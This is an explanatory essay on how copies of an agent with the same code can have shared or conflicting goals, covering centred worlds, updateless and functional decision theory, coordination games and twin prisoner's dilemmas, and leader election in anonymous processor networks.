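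We can therefore distinguish unmarked utility functions, which assign a number u(w) to each possible world w, from marked ones, which assign a number v(w, i) to each pair of a world w and an individual i in it. Such pairs are often called centred worlds. Lewis found an early version in Quine, who wondered what a cat wants when a dog is chasing it. If the cat wants a world in which a cat like it is safe on a roof, then a world that also has a similar cat in a dog's jaws seems to be both what it wants and what it fears. Quine suggested marking a point in each world, such as the centre of gravity of a cat's pineal gland, though he did not finally adopt this idea. The same world can then be desirable or terrible, depending on which cat is marked.

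S's rule is a marked utility function, v(w, i), which gives the number of coins i controls in w. Fixing the mark turns it into an unmarked function. Marking the east inhabitant gives u_east(w) = v(w, east), the east column of the table, and marking the west inhabitant gives the west column. No single unmarked function can represent both runs, because it would have to rank the outcome where east grabs above the outcome where west grabs to match the east run's preference, and below it to match the west run's.

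Skalse's claim is about unmarked functions, and it is true of copies in that sense. S's text alone does not determine an unmarked function. Once each run has its mark, there are two such functions, and they differ. The claim is false for marked functions, because both runs have the same v.

The question of which of these functions is the agent's real goal resembles one about beliefs, on which Lewis and Perry disagree. Perry's example is a madman called Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Suppose that Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way relevant to this belief. Lewis thinks the two men believe the same thing, because each attributes to himself the property of being Hume, though only Hume has that property. Perry gives each belief two objects. The first is a pair consisting of a person and a property, which differs between the two men. They share the second, a function that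 yields the right pair for each believer. Lewis grants that Perry's scheme works as well as his own but finds it needlessly complicated.

The marked function v corresponds to what Heimson and Hume share, and the unmarked functions correspond to what differs. Someone can use v to predict how S will respond to a given input without knowing which run it is, but needs u_east and u_west to tell whether two inhabitants will compete for the same coins. Calling only v, or only the unmarked functions, "the goal" does not change any prediction about the house.

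If the world program calls S once a minute, we must also choose whether the mark picks out the east inhabitant's whole life or a single run. Lewis makes a similar distinction when he imagines an insomniac who knows everything about his life, including that he lies awake all through a certain night, and still wonders what time it is. Lewis concludes that a brief stretch of the man, such as the one at 3:49 a.m., does not know the time. If the mark picks out a single run, the runs at noon and 12:01 have different utility functions even though both are in the east room, and the noon run has no selfish reason to save coins for the later one. The words "resources I control" are compatible with either choice.

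### Goals without the word "I"

An agent does not need a symbol like Self to have a goal that depends on where it is. In the discussion of Skalse's post, Linda Linsefors gave the simpler example of reward learners, which are agents that learn to act so as to increase a reward signal. Two copies will each optimise their own signal, and the two signals are physically distinct. The code may only contain a variable called "reward", but the wiring connects that variable to a different source in each copy.

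Van Merwijk's worms are a more extreme case, since a worm presumably has no variable for anything of the kind. He thought almost all possible agents are like the worms in having goals that depend on their location. He suggested that a designer would have to give two copies a very complex and specific model of the world to make them share one utility function.

A commenter, philh, objected that by Skalse's own definitions the worms would be optimising the same utility function and just taking different actions. This is plausible if each worm eats the food next to it. The total amount of food that worms eat then goes up in both places, so we could describe both worms as optimising that total, or each as optimising its own intake. Both descriptions fit the direction in which the worms push their environment.

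The descriptions imply different behaviour when there is only one piece of food and both worms can reach it. If each worm pushes the other aside, they are working towards different states of the world, and the total no longer explains what they do. If one worm leaves the food to the other whenever that increases the total, philh's description is better. Van Merwijk's suggestion that a difference in location gives the worms different unmarked utility functions therefore holds only if each worm's behaviour depends on what happens to that worm in particular.

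Van Merwijk probably also overestimated how hard it is to give copies a common goal. A rule such as "maximise the number of coins in the house" contains no indexical, and two copies that follow it agree about every outcome. They may still need to know where they are to act, since the east inhabitant has to pick up the coins on its own side of the hall. But they differ only in how they pursue the shared goal, so philh's objection applies to them. Van Merwijk may have been thinking of a simple agent that cannot represent the whole house and responds only to the coins its own sensors detect.

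### A weighted sum of everyone's interests

Slepnev, who comments under the name cousin_it, accepted that copies can have different goals but thought this could only happen to agents that "aren't very smart". He argued that a very smart agent would modify itself at startup, before observing anything. It would replace its selfish goal with the sum of all its copies' selfish utilities, each weighted by the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

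If S is equally likely to be in either room, each weight is one half. Sharing is then worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5, and fighting is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3. One inhabitant grabbing everything is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, whichever inhabitant it is. Suppose selfish copies would end up fighting. Before S knows its room, it can then expect 3 coins if it stays selfish and 5 if it adopts the sum, so adopting the sum is better by its present selfish standard.

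Using the sum prevents the fight but does not favor equal shares, since 10 coins for one inhabitant and none for the other rank as high as 5 each. An uneven prior also tilts the sum toward the more probable position. If S had a probability of 0.8 of being in the east, giving everything to east would be worth 8, and sharing only 5. Giving everything to west would be worth 2, less than the 3 for a fight. Both runs would calculate these same values, including the one that turned out to be in the west.

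Lewis's version of decision theory uses the same weighted sum as Slepnev. It keeps the usual rules for combining probabilities with utilities, but applies them to centred worlds. In Lewis's example, an amnesiac called Lingens is lost in a library. He has worked out that he is either in Stanford, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener library, where it is up, and he knows that there is an amnesiac in each. If both amnesiacs go down, only the one in Stanford gets out, so the same world is good or bad for Lingens depending on which of them he is. If we know the world but not the individual, the value of the world is the sum of v(w, i) over the individuals, each weighted by the probability of being that individual.

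The two differ in what happens after an observation. Lewis's agent changes its probabilities as it perceives more. If it learns that it is in the east room, the weights become 1 and 0, and the sum turns back into the number of coins in the east. Slepnev's agent keeps its initial weights. An agent that already knows it is in the east has no such reason to adopt the sum, since it would give up any preference for its own coins. The proposal therefore depends on S making the change early enough.

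Skalse replied that agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate whenever they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than by fighting. In the house, a fight costs each inhabitant 2 coins compared with sharing, so each could pay up to 2 coins for a guarantee of peace. A very cheap guarantee might be to adopt a shared utility function through acausal trade, a bargain in which each side works out what the other would do without the two communicating. But this incentive applies to any agents with different preferences. Skalse said that if Slepnev's argument worked, we would also be unlikely to find any two very intelligent agents with different utility functions.

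Slepnev answered that copies are a special case. Agents with identical source code reason identically and reach the same result before they observe anything, so trade between them "barely feels like trade at all". Trade between agents with different code is much harder, and he said nobody could yet formalise it.

This is a good answer to Skalse's comparison, but it relies on a moment before the first observation, which a program may not have. If the world program calls `S("east")` and `S("west")`, each run starts with its room's name as input. S could still work out what it would have wanted before receiving the name and act on that. Slepnev describes the change in roughly these terms, as making one's preferences "updateless" over possible future observations. An agent built to reason like this would not need to rewrite its code, but it would never have been selfish in the ordinary sense.

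Van Merwijk raised three difficulties. The agent may be unable to change its source code without first processing observations, for instance if it needs an external device to reprogram itself. By the time S has found the device, it may know which room it is in and no longer have a reason to adopt the sum. The agent may also be unaware that it has copies, in which case it has no other interests to include in the sum. Finally, many plausible agents would need a significant change of architecture to adopt the sum. Two human sociopaths, for example, could not replace their goals with an average of the two without substantial changes to their brains. Van Merwijk thought that an agent following timeless decision theory, a relative of Dai's updateless theory, could make the change, but that it would be imprudent to assume that most future AI systems will be such agents.

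The last of these difficulties is about which agents are likely to exist, and it does not show that an agent able to adopt the weighted sum would be wrong to do so. The other two are more serious because they also apply to intelligent agents. Intelligence does not help S if nothing in its experience suggests that there is another room, or if it cannot reach its own code in time. Slepnev replied that he mostly meant idealised agents that follow updateless decision theory, not humans. With that restriction, his proposal is compatible with Skalse's claim, since the sum has something to reconcile only if the copies' selfish utilities differ.

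### How an agent comes to be selfish

The discussion so far has assumed that S cares about its own coins. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes three ways to design an agent that cares about itself. These designs give different results when the agent has copies.

Agents with the same code can have different goals if their utility function depends on what each agent perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward it receives as input. Linsefors's reward learners also work this way. Each copy receives its own input, so copying the code creates a new goal that may conflict with the original's.

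Another option is to give the agent a fixed utility function over worlds, with a detailed description of the agent written into it. If the description fits only the east inhabitant, a copy of the code in the west room will also work for the east inhabitant, so only the original is selfish, although both have the same unmarked utility function. Dai notes that this design cannot explain human selfishness, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

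The remaining option is a utility function that changes with experience. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who did not make it. In the original house, both runs of S see a lit lamp and a clock at 0, so each continues to care about both inhabitants. If the lamp in the west is off, each run stops caring about the other as soon as it sees its own lamp. Exact duplicates therefore share a goal for as long as they remain exact duplicates, whereas Kaplan's account of "I" allows them to have conflicting goals from the start.

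A commenter on Dai's post questions the need for a detailed description, since an agent can point at itself instead. The commenter compares this to a file offset, a number that gives the position of something in a computer's stored data. On a computer with different files, the same number leads to different data, but if we move the whole computer, the number still leads to the same data. A brain could contain such a pointer from birth, because the pointer picks out whichever individual it is in. Vaniver explains Alice and Bob this way, and it seems a more natural account of human selfishness than an inborn description.

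Dai objects that an agent with perception-based selfishness, or with selfishness that changes with experience, would want to become a different kind of agent. The discussion under his post includes an example. Somebody is about to copy an egoist, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist has an even chance of being either copy, so it values the selfish choice at ½ × 1 = 0.5 and the generous choice at ½ × 2 = 1, and would like the copy to choose generously. But if the copy is still an egoist, it will compare 1 unit with nothing and choose selfishly. The egoist therefore has a reason to change its values before the copying begins.

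Dai thinks an artificial agent whose values change with experience would freeze them as they are now. If S did this after seeing that it was in the east room, it would permanently care only about the east inhabitant. A human might instead regard the earlier changes as mistakes and try to undo them. Dai points out that anyone who rewinds their values to before their first observation is no longer selfish. S would then care about both inhabitants again, much as Slepnev's weighted sum requires. Dai did not know whether we should freeze our values, rewind them or keep our current, apparently irrational way of deciding.

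## Choosing one policy for every call

An S that has rewound its values cares about both inhabitants of the house, but it must still decide what to do when it sees a lit lamp. On the one-agent answer, it makes a single decision for all the runs that the decision affects. The agent is the function that S computes, and a run is a place where a value of that function appears. Two pocket calculators that multiply 7 by 8 both show 56, although neither sends a signal to the other. If 7 times 8 were something else, both displays would be different. Two outputs of S can have the same kind of dependence, called a logical correlation, because the same program computes both.

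S contains no random element, so its output for "lamp on" is fixed before any machine computes it, just as the product of 7 and 8 is. People who hold this view don't think that rules out a choice, because S's deliberation is the computation that produces the output, and S doesn't know the output until it finishes deliberating. For S, choosing means working out which output would be best if it appeared everywhere the function is used.

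### Every call with the same input

Dai's algorithm finds every call with the input S has received and picks the output that is best overall. It was the first version of updateless decision theory and is now known as UDT1. *Towards a New Decision Theory* also covers programs that are logically related to S but don't call it directly. A world program may instead call a routine that always gives the same outputs as S, or one that returns only the first bit of what S would return. S's choice then affects that program too.

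S can rarely prove what all the consequences would be. Dai therefore gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each one is. He does not say how it would work, and treats this as an open problem.

One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging. The agent has $100, and Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. Should the agent pay once it learns that the coin landed heads?

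McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out UDT1 as a formula. With small letters for a single input and output, it is:

```
EU_x(y) = sum over all E of  M(x, y, E) × U(E)
```

x is the input S has received, and y is an output it might return. The agent cares about a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on, and E lists one possible execution history for each. U(E) is the utility of those histories. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(x, y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned y on input x. For any x and y, these probabilities add up to 1. EU_x(y) is therefore the expected utility of returning y, and S returns the output with the highest value.

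In counterfactual mugging, P1 is the world where the coin lands heads and P2 the world where it lands tails. Let U be the average of the final balances in P1 and P2, and suppose that Omega predicts perfectly. If S pays on the input "heads", the balances are $0 and $10,100, so the expected utility is 5,050. If S refuses, both balances are $100 and the expected utility is 100, so S should pay. Omega need not be a good predictor, because paying costs $100 in one world and is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving $10,000 in the other by more than one percentage point.

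The theory is called updateless because the formula keeps the tails world at half weight even though S has seen heads. An agent that updated on seeing heads would set the probability of tails to zero and keep its money. In many problems the two agents choose the same way, because S can ignore any program that never calls S with the input S has received and does not otherwise depend on S's output. The agent in Dai's urn example therefore makes the usual predictions about the next ball.

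### Copies with different numbers

In February 2010 Dai described a game that seemed to defeat UDT1. Omega has copied you and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. Both copies care about the total:

```
1  first  = S(1)
2  second = S(2)
3  total  = 20 if first and second differ, otherwise 0
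```

Two people would probably settle this at once, with number 1 choosing A and number 2 choosing B. When readers offered solutions, Dai replied that the difficulty was whether an algorithm could find the right choice from logical correlation alone, and whether the same algorithm would work on every other problem it might face.

To evaluate A on input 1, UDT1 has to estimate what S(1) = A implies about S(2), since the payoff depends on both. If it implies that S(2) is also A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies that S(2) is B. Both options then appear to be worth nothing, and the copies do get nothing if their outputs match.

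Now suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so both options appear to be worth $20. UDT1 is indifferent and might as well return A. But on input 2 the same reasoning leads to the same tie and it also returns A, so the copies get nothing, although each expected $20.

The trouble is that UDT1 considers one input at a time. It controls every call S(1) together, but it treats S(2) as something to predict. Dai's correction, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares complete policies. In McAllister's notation, where f is a policy:

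```
EU(f) = sum over all E of  M(f, E) × U(E)
```

M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S followed the whole of f. The candidates come from a set I, which contains every policy that S might be following as far as it knows. S finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility, and only then looks at its input x and returns f*(x). The numbered copies have four policies to compare:

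| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $20 |
| f4 | B | A | $20 |

Policies f3 and f4 still tie, but the tie is harmless. The comparison does not use the input, so both runs perform the same calculation and break the tie the same way, for instance by taking the first policy listed. Both select f3. The run with input 1 returns A, the run with input 2 returns B, and they collect $20. Without the numbers, the copies would receive the same input, and no policy could make their outputs differ.

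The number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With two possible outputs, ten inputs allow 1,024 policies and forty inputs allow more than a trillion. Dai's inputs include everything the agent remembers and perceives, so no realistic agent could compare every policy. UDT1.1 is therefore better understood as a definition of the right choice than as a program anyone could run.

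### Does UDT1 only need a better intuition?

McAllister objected that the example with numbered copies does not require giving up UDT1. The definition of UDT1 leaves M almost entirely open, so we can choose an M that works. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to copy 2 returning B whatever copy 1 does, and to copy 1 returning A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 then calculates an expected payoff of $20 for A and $0 for B, so it returns A. Copy 2 calculates the reverse and returns B. The agent therefore wins while still meeting the definition of UDT1.

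Nesov called this cheating. By adjusting M, we can make a UDT1 agent do anything, so the same method would "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice in any situation. A mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general way of estimating what follows from what, not something we fill in after deciding what the agent ought to do.

McAllister responded with conditions on M that do not mention the right answer. M must be certain about what follows from each output, and its prediction must come true. If somebody changed the output of one run, the result must also be what M had predicted for that output. Suppose such an M led both copies to return A. For copy 1, M would predict that A yields nothing and that B yields $20, because copy 2's output would still be A. Copy 1 would therefore return B, which contradicts the supposition. For the same reason, the copies cannot both return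 B. Only two intuitions meet the conditions, and the copies win with either.

This is a much better answer, but Nesov asked which of the two intuitions the agent would actually have. Nothing in the game favours either one, so he thought an honest intuition would be uncertain, though it might lean slightly one way. McAllister suggested breaking the tie by alphabetical order, but said he was not optimistic about extending his conditions to other games.

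A small change to the payoffs supports his point. Suppose the numbered copies get $10 each if both return A, $20 each if both return B, and nothing if they differ. An intuition that leads both to return A meets every condition, since either copy would lose by switching alone. But if they compared the four policies, both would return B and get twice as much. To apply the condition about interference, we change one run's output while holding the other's fixed, as we would with two independent players. Even in Dai's original game, someone who selects one intuition for both copies has in effect selected a policy for them, which is the step UDT1.1 adds.

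Nesov did not consider UDT1.1 a complete answer. He thought it was clear how an agent that has not yet seen its number can control both copies, but far from clear how a copy that has seen a 1 can control one that has seen a 2. Two agents with nothing in common can also face a coordination problem, even though they were never the same agent. He expected that their problem had a solution, and that it would work for the copies too.

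### Button games and a common goal

Slepnev used two games to show what UDT1 can do and what requires UDT1.1. In the simpler game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. Both winning outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own choice. UDT1 is still enough, because if Alice and Bob run the same program and see the same things, the program can prove that pressing button 2 in this situation yields $200 and pressing button 1 yields $100.

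In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press. The two instructions may be the same or different. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. This game has only one equilibrium, but UDT1 may fail to find it. A player told to press button 1 looks for a proof that if everyone with this instruction obeys, the prize will be $500. There is no easy proof, because the other player may have received the other instruction, and the prize also depends on the response to that instruction.

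UDT1.1 avoids this difficulty because "press whichever button the experimenter names" is a single policy, and it earns $500 every time. If the experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose each instruction, a policy of always pressing button 1 makes both players obey a quarter of the time and exactly one obey half the time, so it earns ¼ × 500 + ½ × 100 = $175 on average. A policy of pressing whichever button the experimenter doesn't name earns nothing.

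A commenter on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev's post on these problems, suggested that UDT1 might be able to solve the instruction game after all. Obeying raises the prize from $100 to $500 if the other player obeys, and from nothing to $100 if the other player disobeys. A UDT1 player should therefore obey unless it thinks that obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. Slepnev replied that he had in mind a strict version of UDT1, in which the agent acts only on what it can prove. With a mathematical intuition in place of proofs, UDT1 might or might not solve the game, and nobody could tell which until someone had formalised the intuition.

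The commenter also suspected that UDT1.1 merely adds a way of breaking ties. Slepnev answered with a version of Dai's game in which both copies prefer one of the two winning combinations, for example because each gets $12 instead of $10 when copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. The best policy is then unique, but a UDT1 agent that relies on proofs still cannot find it, because S(1) = A does not by itself imply any particular payoff.

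Slepnev's main claim covers any game where all players have the same utility function. He argued that it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone in such a game to use updateless decision theory, and that this equilibrium gives them the highest expected utility they can reach. A player can therefore adopt the best joint policy without proving that the others run the same program. It only has to expect them to be rational, since nobody gains by cheating when all want the same outcome. One reader pointed out that following the best joint policy may be a mistake if the others have settled on something else. Slepnev agreed that it would be more accurate to say that players are justified in assuming the others will follow the best joint policy, and said that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

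If he is right, success in these games is little evidence of how many agents there are. Two strangers with a common goal have the same reason to follow the best joint policy as two runs of S do. Someone who thinks there are two agents can accept UDT1.1's recommendation for the numbered copies and still say that two agents carry it out.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Slepnev noted that his argument does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where the players assign different utilities to the same outcome. In that game, it matters whether we treat copies as two players or as one function.

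Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a version with large sums of money. As *Psychological Twin Prisoner’s Dilemma* relates it, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, with these results:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
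| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

We can first treat the twins as two players. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the twin defects, the agent gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Either way, defecting is worth $1,000 more, and nothing the agent does in her room can affect the other room. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause, she should therefore defect. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000.

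The second calculation treats the twins as one function that returns the same action in both rooms. The only possible results are then $1,000,000 each if it returns "cooperate" and $1,000 each if it returns "defect", so it should return "cooperate". This calculation uses the same table as the first but leaves out the cells in which the twins act differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second calculation. Under their functional decision theory, an agent regards what it decides as the value of a mathematical function that may be computed in several places, and it asks which value would lead to the best result if the function had that value everywhere. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also defends the theory, describes it as a generalisation of Dai's. The paper argues that the correlation between the twins' actions is not spurious, so an agent who asks what would happen if she defected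 should take into account that her twin would defect too.

The case for the theory rests partly on its results in other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it earns more than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. It also does better than evidential decision theory, which chooses the act that would be the best news, in a problem where a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is harmless there, so giving it up would be a pure loss. The theory beats both rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him once you reach the city, so an agent that would refuse to pay after arriving never gets the ride.

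In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent who earns more is not necessarily more rational. He imagines that Twinky and her clone, who each care only about themselves, have been arrested. If both confess, each spends five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each spends one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confessing is the only Nash equilibrium. Schwarz concludes that if they are rational they will each serve five years, and that they would do better if they were irrational. He sees nothing paradoxical in this, because rationality is a disadvantage in other situations too. If Donald is known to be rational, Stormy can profit by blackmailing him, since he will prefer paying hush money to being exposed. If he were known to be irrational enough to refuse at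 his own expense, she would leave him alone.

The comparison with blackmail is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Twinky should confess. Someone who treats the twins as one function agrees that no one should choose an act that is worse in every possible case, but denies that "I confess and my clone stays silent" is a possible case. If the clones are exact duplicates in matching cells, it cannot happen, and a calculation that relies on it has a false premise. Schwarz can answer that Twinky's confession would still not cause her clone's, and that a rational agent should compare her options with everything outside her influence held fixed. Adding up the years in prison cannot resolve this dispute, which is about what to hold fixed when we imagine an agent doing something she will not do.

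### When the copies want different things

In the dilemma over the coins in the hall, selfish runs of S that receive the same input will act alike. S can therefore only choose between sharing, which gives each inhabitant 5 coins, and fighting, which leaves each with 3. Both selfish utility functions favour sharing, so the runs can agree on what to do.

The two runs no longer agree if the world program tells S which room it is in. There are then four policies. The east run counts only east's coins, so it calculates that the best policy is "grab in the east, hold back in the west", which gives it 10 coins. The west run calculates that the reverse is best. Each run carries out its own part of the policy it chose, so both grab and get 3 coins each. UDT1.1 worked for the numbered copies because both runs calculated the same f*. Here the runs have different utility functions, so each calculates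 a different best policy and wrongly assumes that the other will follow it.

McAllister's formulas exclude this situation by definition. U, which is part of the algorithm's specification, assigns a number to lists of histories without singling out any inhabitant. Runs of one UDT1.1 algorithm therefore always have the same goal. If S adopts the weighted sum that Slepnev proposed for copies, the theory applies to the coins as well. With equal weights, the other three outcomes tie and a fight ranks below them. Any fixed tie-breaking rule then prevents a fight, but the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

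Slepnev gives a practical reason for leaving the dilemma out. To cooperate safely with someone who would gain by betraying you, you need detailed proofs about how their mind works, and people cannot produce such proofs about each other. When everyone has the same goal, no one gains by betraying the others. He admits that excluding even the perfectly symmetric case, where the players are exact copies, is "a bit worrying", but thinks it might be better to leave that case to a future theory of bargaining than to treat it as a borderline example of acting without conflict.

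Dai had met the same difficulty in a game less hostile than a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, identical apart from their preferences, each choose C or D. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one that chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Each would rather be the one playing D, so if each selects its own favourite policy, both play D and get nothing. Dai could see no principled way for them to settle on one of the good outcomes. He already doubted that logical correlation is enough to produce a fair result among agents with different preferences, because with the numbered copies it was not enough even when the preferences were the same. He thought it might be necessary first to specify a fair way of merging preferences, and then to work out how to get agents to join.

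*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises the related problem of how two agents that follow updateless decision theory are supposed to predict and trust each other. Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium assume that they play the game many times, in reality or in imagination, and learn from the results. In a prisoner's dilemma, such learning leads to mutual defection, so it does not explain how separate updateless agents would come to cooperate. Copies that receive the same input avoid this problem only because their outputs cannot differ.

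It also matters whose goal the policy serves. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagines two people who each design an AI. The programs face some problems alone and then play one prisoner's dilemma against each other, with their source code hidden, and each designer receives their own program's total score. If the designers would defect against each other in person, it seems they should write programs that defect. The commenter wanted to avoid a special exception for this game, and suggested that on every input X, a program should return the entry for X in the complete table of outputs that its creator would write with unlimited time. Such a table is a policy, and a programmer who runs the same program in two rooms and cares about both would write "cooperate" in it. Two rivals might both write "defect", even if their programs otherwise turned out very similar.

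Slepnev also criticized functional decision theory itself, finding it "mystifying" that Yudkowsky and Soares had gone back to something like UDT1. Under their theory, an agent chooses the best output of a function, but the numbered copies show that choosing the best output for each input separately may not produce the best policy. If the "output" is a complete policy, the theory can handle the copies as UDT1.1 does.

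### The function or the run

An agent that cooperates with its twin may still wonder whether it is the function, which has a value in each of two rooms, or the run in this room, which happens to match the run in the other room.

Nesov argues for identifying with the function because a policy can determine which runs exist as well as what they do. He imagines copies in distant rooms numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, where they can't see the numbers. Each copy writes an integer on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if its number is within 1 of that integer. If the policy is to write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied. If it is to write 5, rooms 4 and 5 are occupied. If it is to write 7, all the rooms are empty.

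A copy that regards itself as the agent will find it hard to describe this choice, because it takes its own existence for granted and asks only what it can do to the other rooms. The policy also determines whether anyone is in its own room. The function has a value whether or not anyone computes it, so we can compare what would happen for each value. Nesov finds the same structure in a case where a grandfather will have children only if his grandchildren would take one box in Newcomb's problem. A grandchild who would take both boxes is never born, so the grandchild is not choosing between two futures of the same person.

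The argument shows that a decision can't always start from a list of existing runs, but it doesn't show that the agent is a function. A designer choosing a policy for the five rooms would make the same comparison without being the policy. Nesov also raises a problem for his own side, which is that if you are an algorithm, it is unclear which one you are and which runs are running you. An algorithm that deliberates too long may lose its influence over runs that have to act sooner, and an early decision may change which algorithm a run later executes.

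Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is puzzled by how confidently people adopt this "algorithmic ontology", the view that for the purposes of decision theory you are an algorithm. He shares the intuition that you should cooperate with an exact copy, but denies that it supports the view. You could regard yourself and your copy as two separate physical things and still treat your own cooperation as strong evidence that your copy will cooperate. Evidential decision theory would then recommend cooperating.

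In the discussion that followed, someone replied that an algorithm at least gives decision theory a definite subject. If an AI knows its own source code S, "the consequences of my doing X" can mean whatever follows logically from the statement that S outputs X. No agent could know itself as a physical object in enough detail to give a comparable definition. The same person conceded that the proposal does not say how humans should choose, since we do not know our own source code, and was somewhat suspicious of it for this reason. DiGiovanni thought "decision" might just be a vague concept. An agent could still ask what to expect given that its brain goes through the process it calls deciding to do X.

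Another participant argued from the size of the universe. A human body can take only finitely many forms, so an infinite universe will almost certainly contain exact copies of you. If you are a particular run, there are infinitely many candidates for being you, but if you are an algorithm, there is only one. DiGiovanni answered that a copy of him is not him, and that he did not see how to establish the contrary "without assuming the algorithmic ontology in the first place". He is right that the argument is circular. The physics, if correct, implies that the copies exist but not that they are all one agent, so someone who counts two runs in the house can also count infinitely many in the universe.

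The participant also claimed that the algorithmic view is more general, because algorithms can simulate anything physical. DiGiovanni replied that decision theorists use the view to support a more specific claim, that it is sensible to regard yourself as an algorithm over and above your particular physical instantiation. He finds it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions we use to describe physical processes.

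Whether an agent regards itself as a single run or as the function doesn't change its action in a prisoner's dilemma between exact duplicates, but it does in counterfactual mugging. A run that has seen the coin land heads knows that in its world paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. If it regards itself as this run and cares only about its own balance, it refuses under evidential reasoning, because its payment is not evidence of any gain it could still receive. If it regards itself as the function, it pays, because its output also determines what Omega predicts in the tails world.

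## When copies can act differently and when they cannot

Exact duplicates of S return the same output whether S regards itself as a function or as a run. The numbered copies in Dai's game could return different outputs only because Omega had given them different inputs. Computer scientists have worked out what happens when copies can also send each other messages, and which differences are enough to let them act differently. They usually write about processors, which are machines that each hold a state and exchange messages over links. When all the processors execute one program, each carries out its own run.

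### A ring that cannot choose a leader

In the leader-election problem, exactly one processor must decide that it is the leader, and all the others must decide that they are not. Dana Angluin studied the problem in 1980. *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks* (Kranakis, 1996) describes her paper as the first serious study of networks whose processors have no names. She asked how much a processor must know about its own identity, the other processors and the layout of the network before the network can do anything useful.

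Suppose that two or more processors form a ring. They run the same deterministic program, start in the same state and have no names. They work in rounds, and in each round every processor sends messages to its neighbours, receives theirs and computes its next state. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes, proves by induction that the processors are in the same state after every round:

1. Before the first round, all the processors are in the same state, by assumption.
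2. Suppose they are all in the same state after round k. The state determines what a processor sends, so in round k + 1 they all send the same messages and therefore all receive the same messages. A processor's state and the messages it receives determine its next state, so they are all in the same state after round k + 1.

If one processor becomes the leader, all the others do so in the same round, so the ring has either no leader or as many leaders as processors.

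Telling the processors how large the ring is does not help, because they all learn the same number. Being able to tell clockwise from counterclockwise does not help either, because they all use the two directions in the same way.

In *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, Fokkink proves a similar result for processors that do not run in lockstep. He calls a configuration symmetric if all the processors are in the same state and all the links carry the same messages. When one processor takes a step, the others can take the same step after it, which makes the configuration symmetric again. The processors might move in an order that breaks the symmetry, but no program can guarantee that they will.

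With two processors, the proof shows why a telephone between the east and west rooms would not help. Someone proposed such a channel in the discussion of *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post about playing games against an exact copy of yourself. The poster replied that you could predict the message you would receive by asking yourself what you would send.

### When two processors are similar

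In other layouts, processors running the same program can end up in different states. If three processors are connected in a line, only the middle one has two neighbours, so the program can make any processor with two neighbours the leader. The leader can then give the other two different names, which means that one difference the program can detect is enough to distinguish all three.

Ralph Johnson and Fred Schneider (1985) defined a relation called similarity to identify when no program can guarantee a lasting difference between two processors. Roughly, two processors are similar if, whatever program all the processors run, some order of steps keeps bringing the two into the same state. Similarity depends on how the system starts and how its parts are linked, so we can check for it before writing a program.

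If every processor is similar to at least one other, no program can reliably select exactly one. Whenever the program permanently selects a processor, there is an order of steps in which it also selects a similar one. But if some processor is similar to no other, and the processors have a description of the layout, they can exchange messages until each has determined its group of similar processors. The processor alone in its group then selects itself.

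Kranakis describes a related test based on a processor's "view" of the network. The view consists of the processor's own input, then its neighbours' inputs, then their neighbours' inputs, and so on without end, along with the labels on the links. Two processors in a network of N need to compare only the first N − 1 steps of their views, because views that match that far match at every later step. Groups of processors with the same view are always equal in size, so either every processor shares its view with another or none does.

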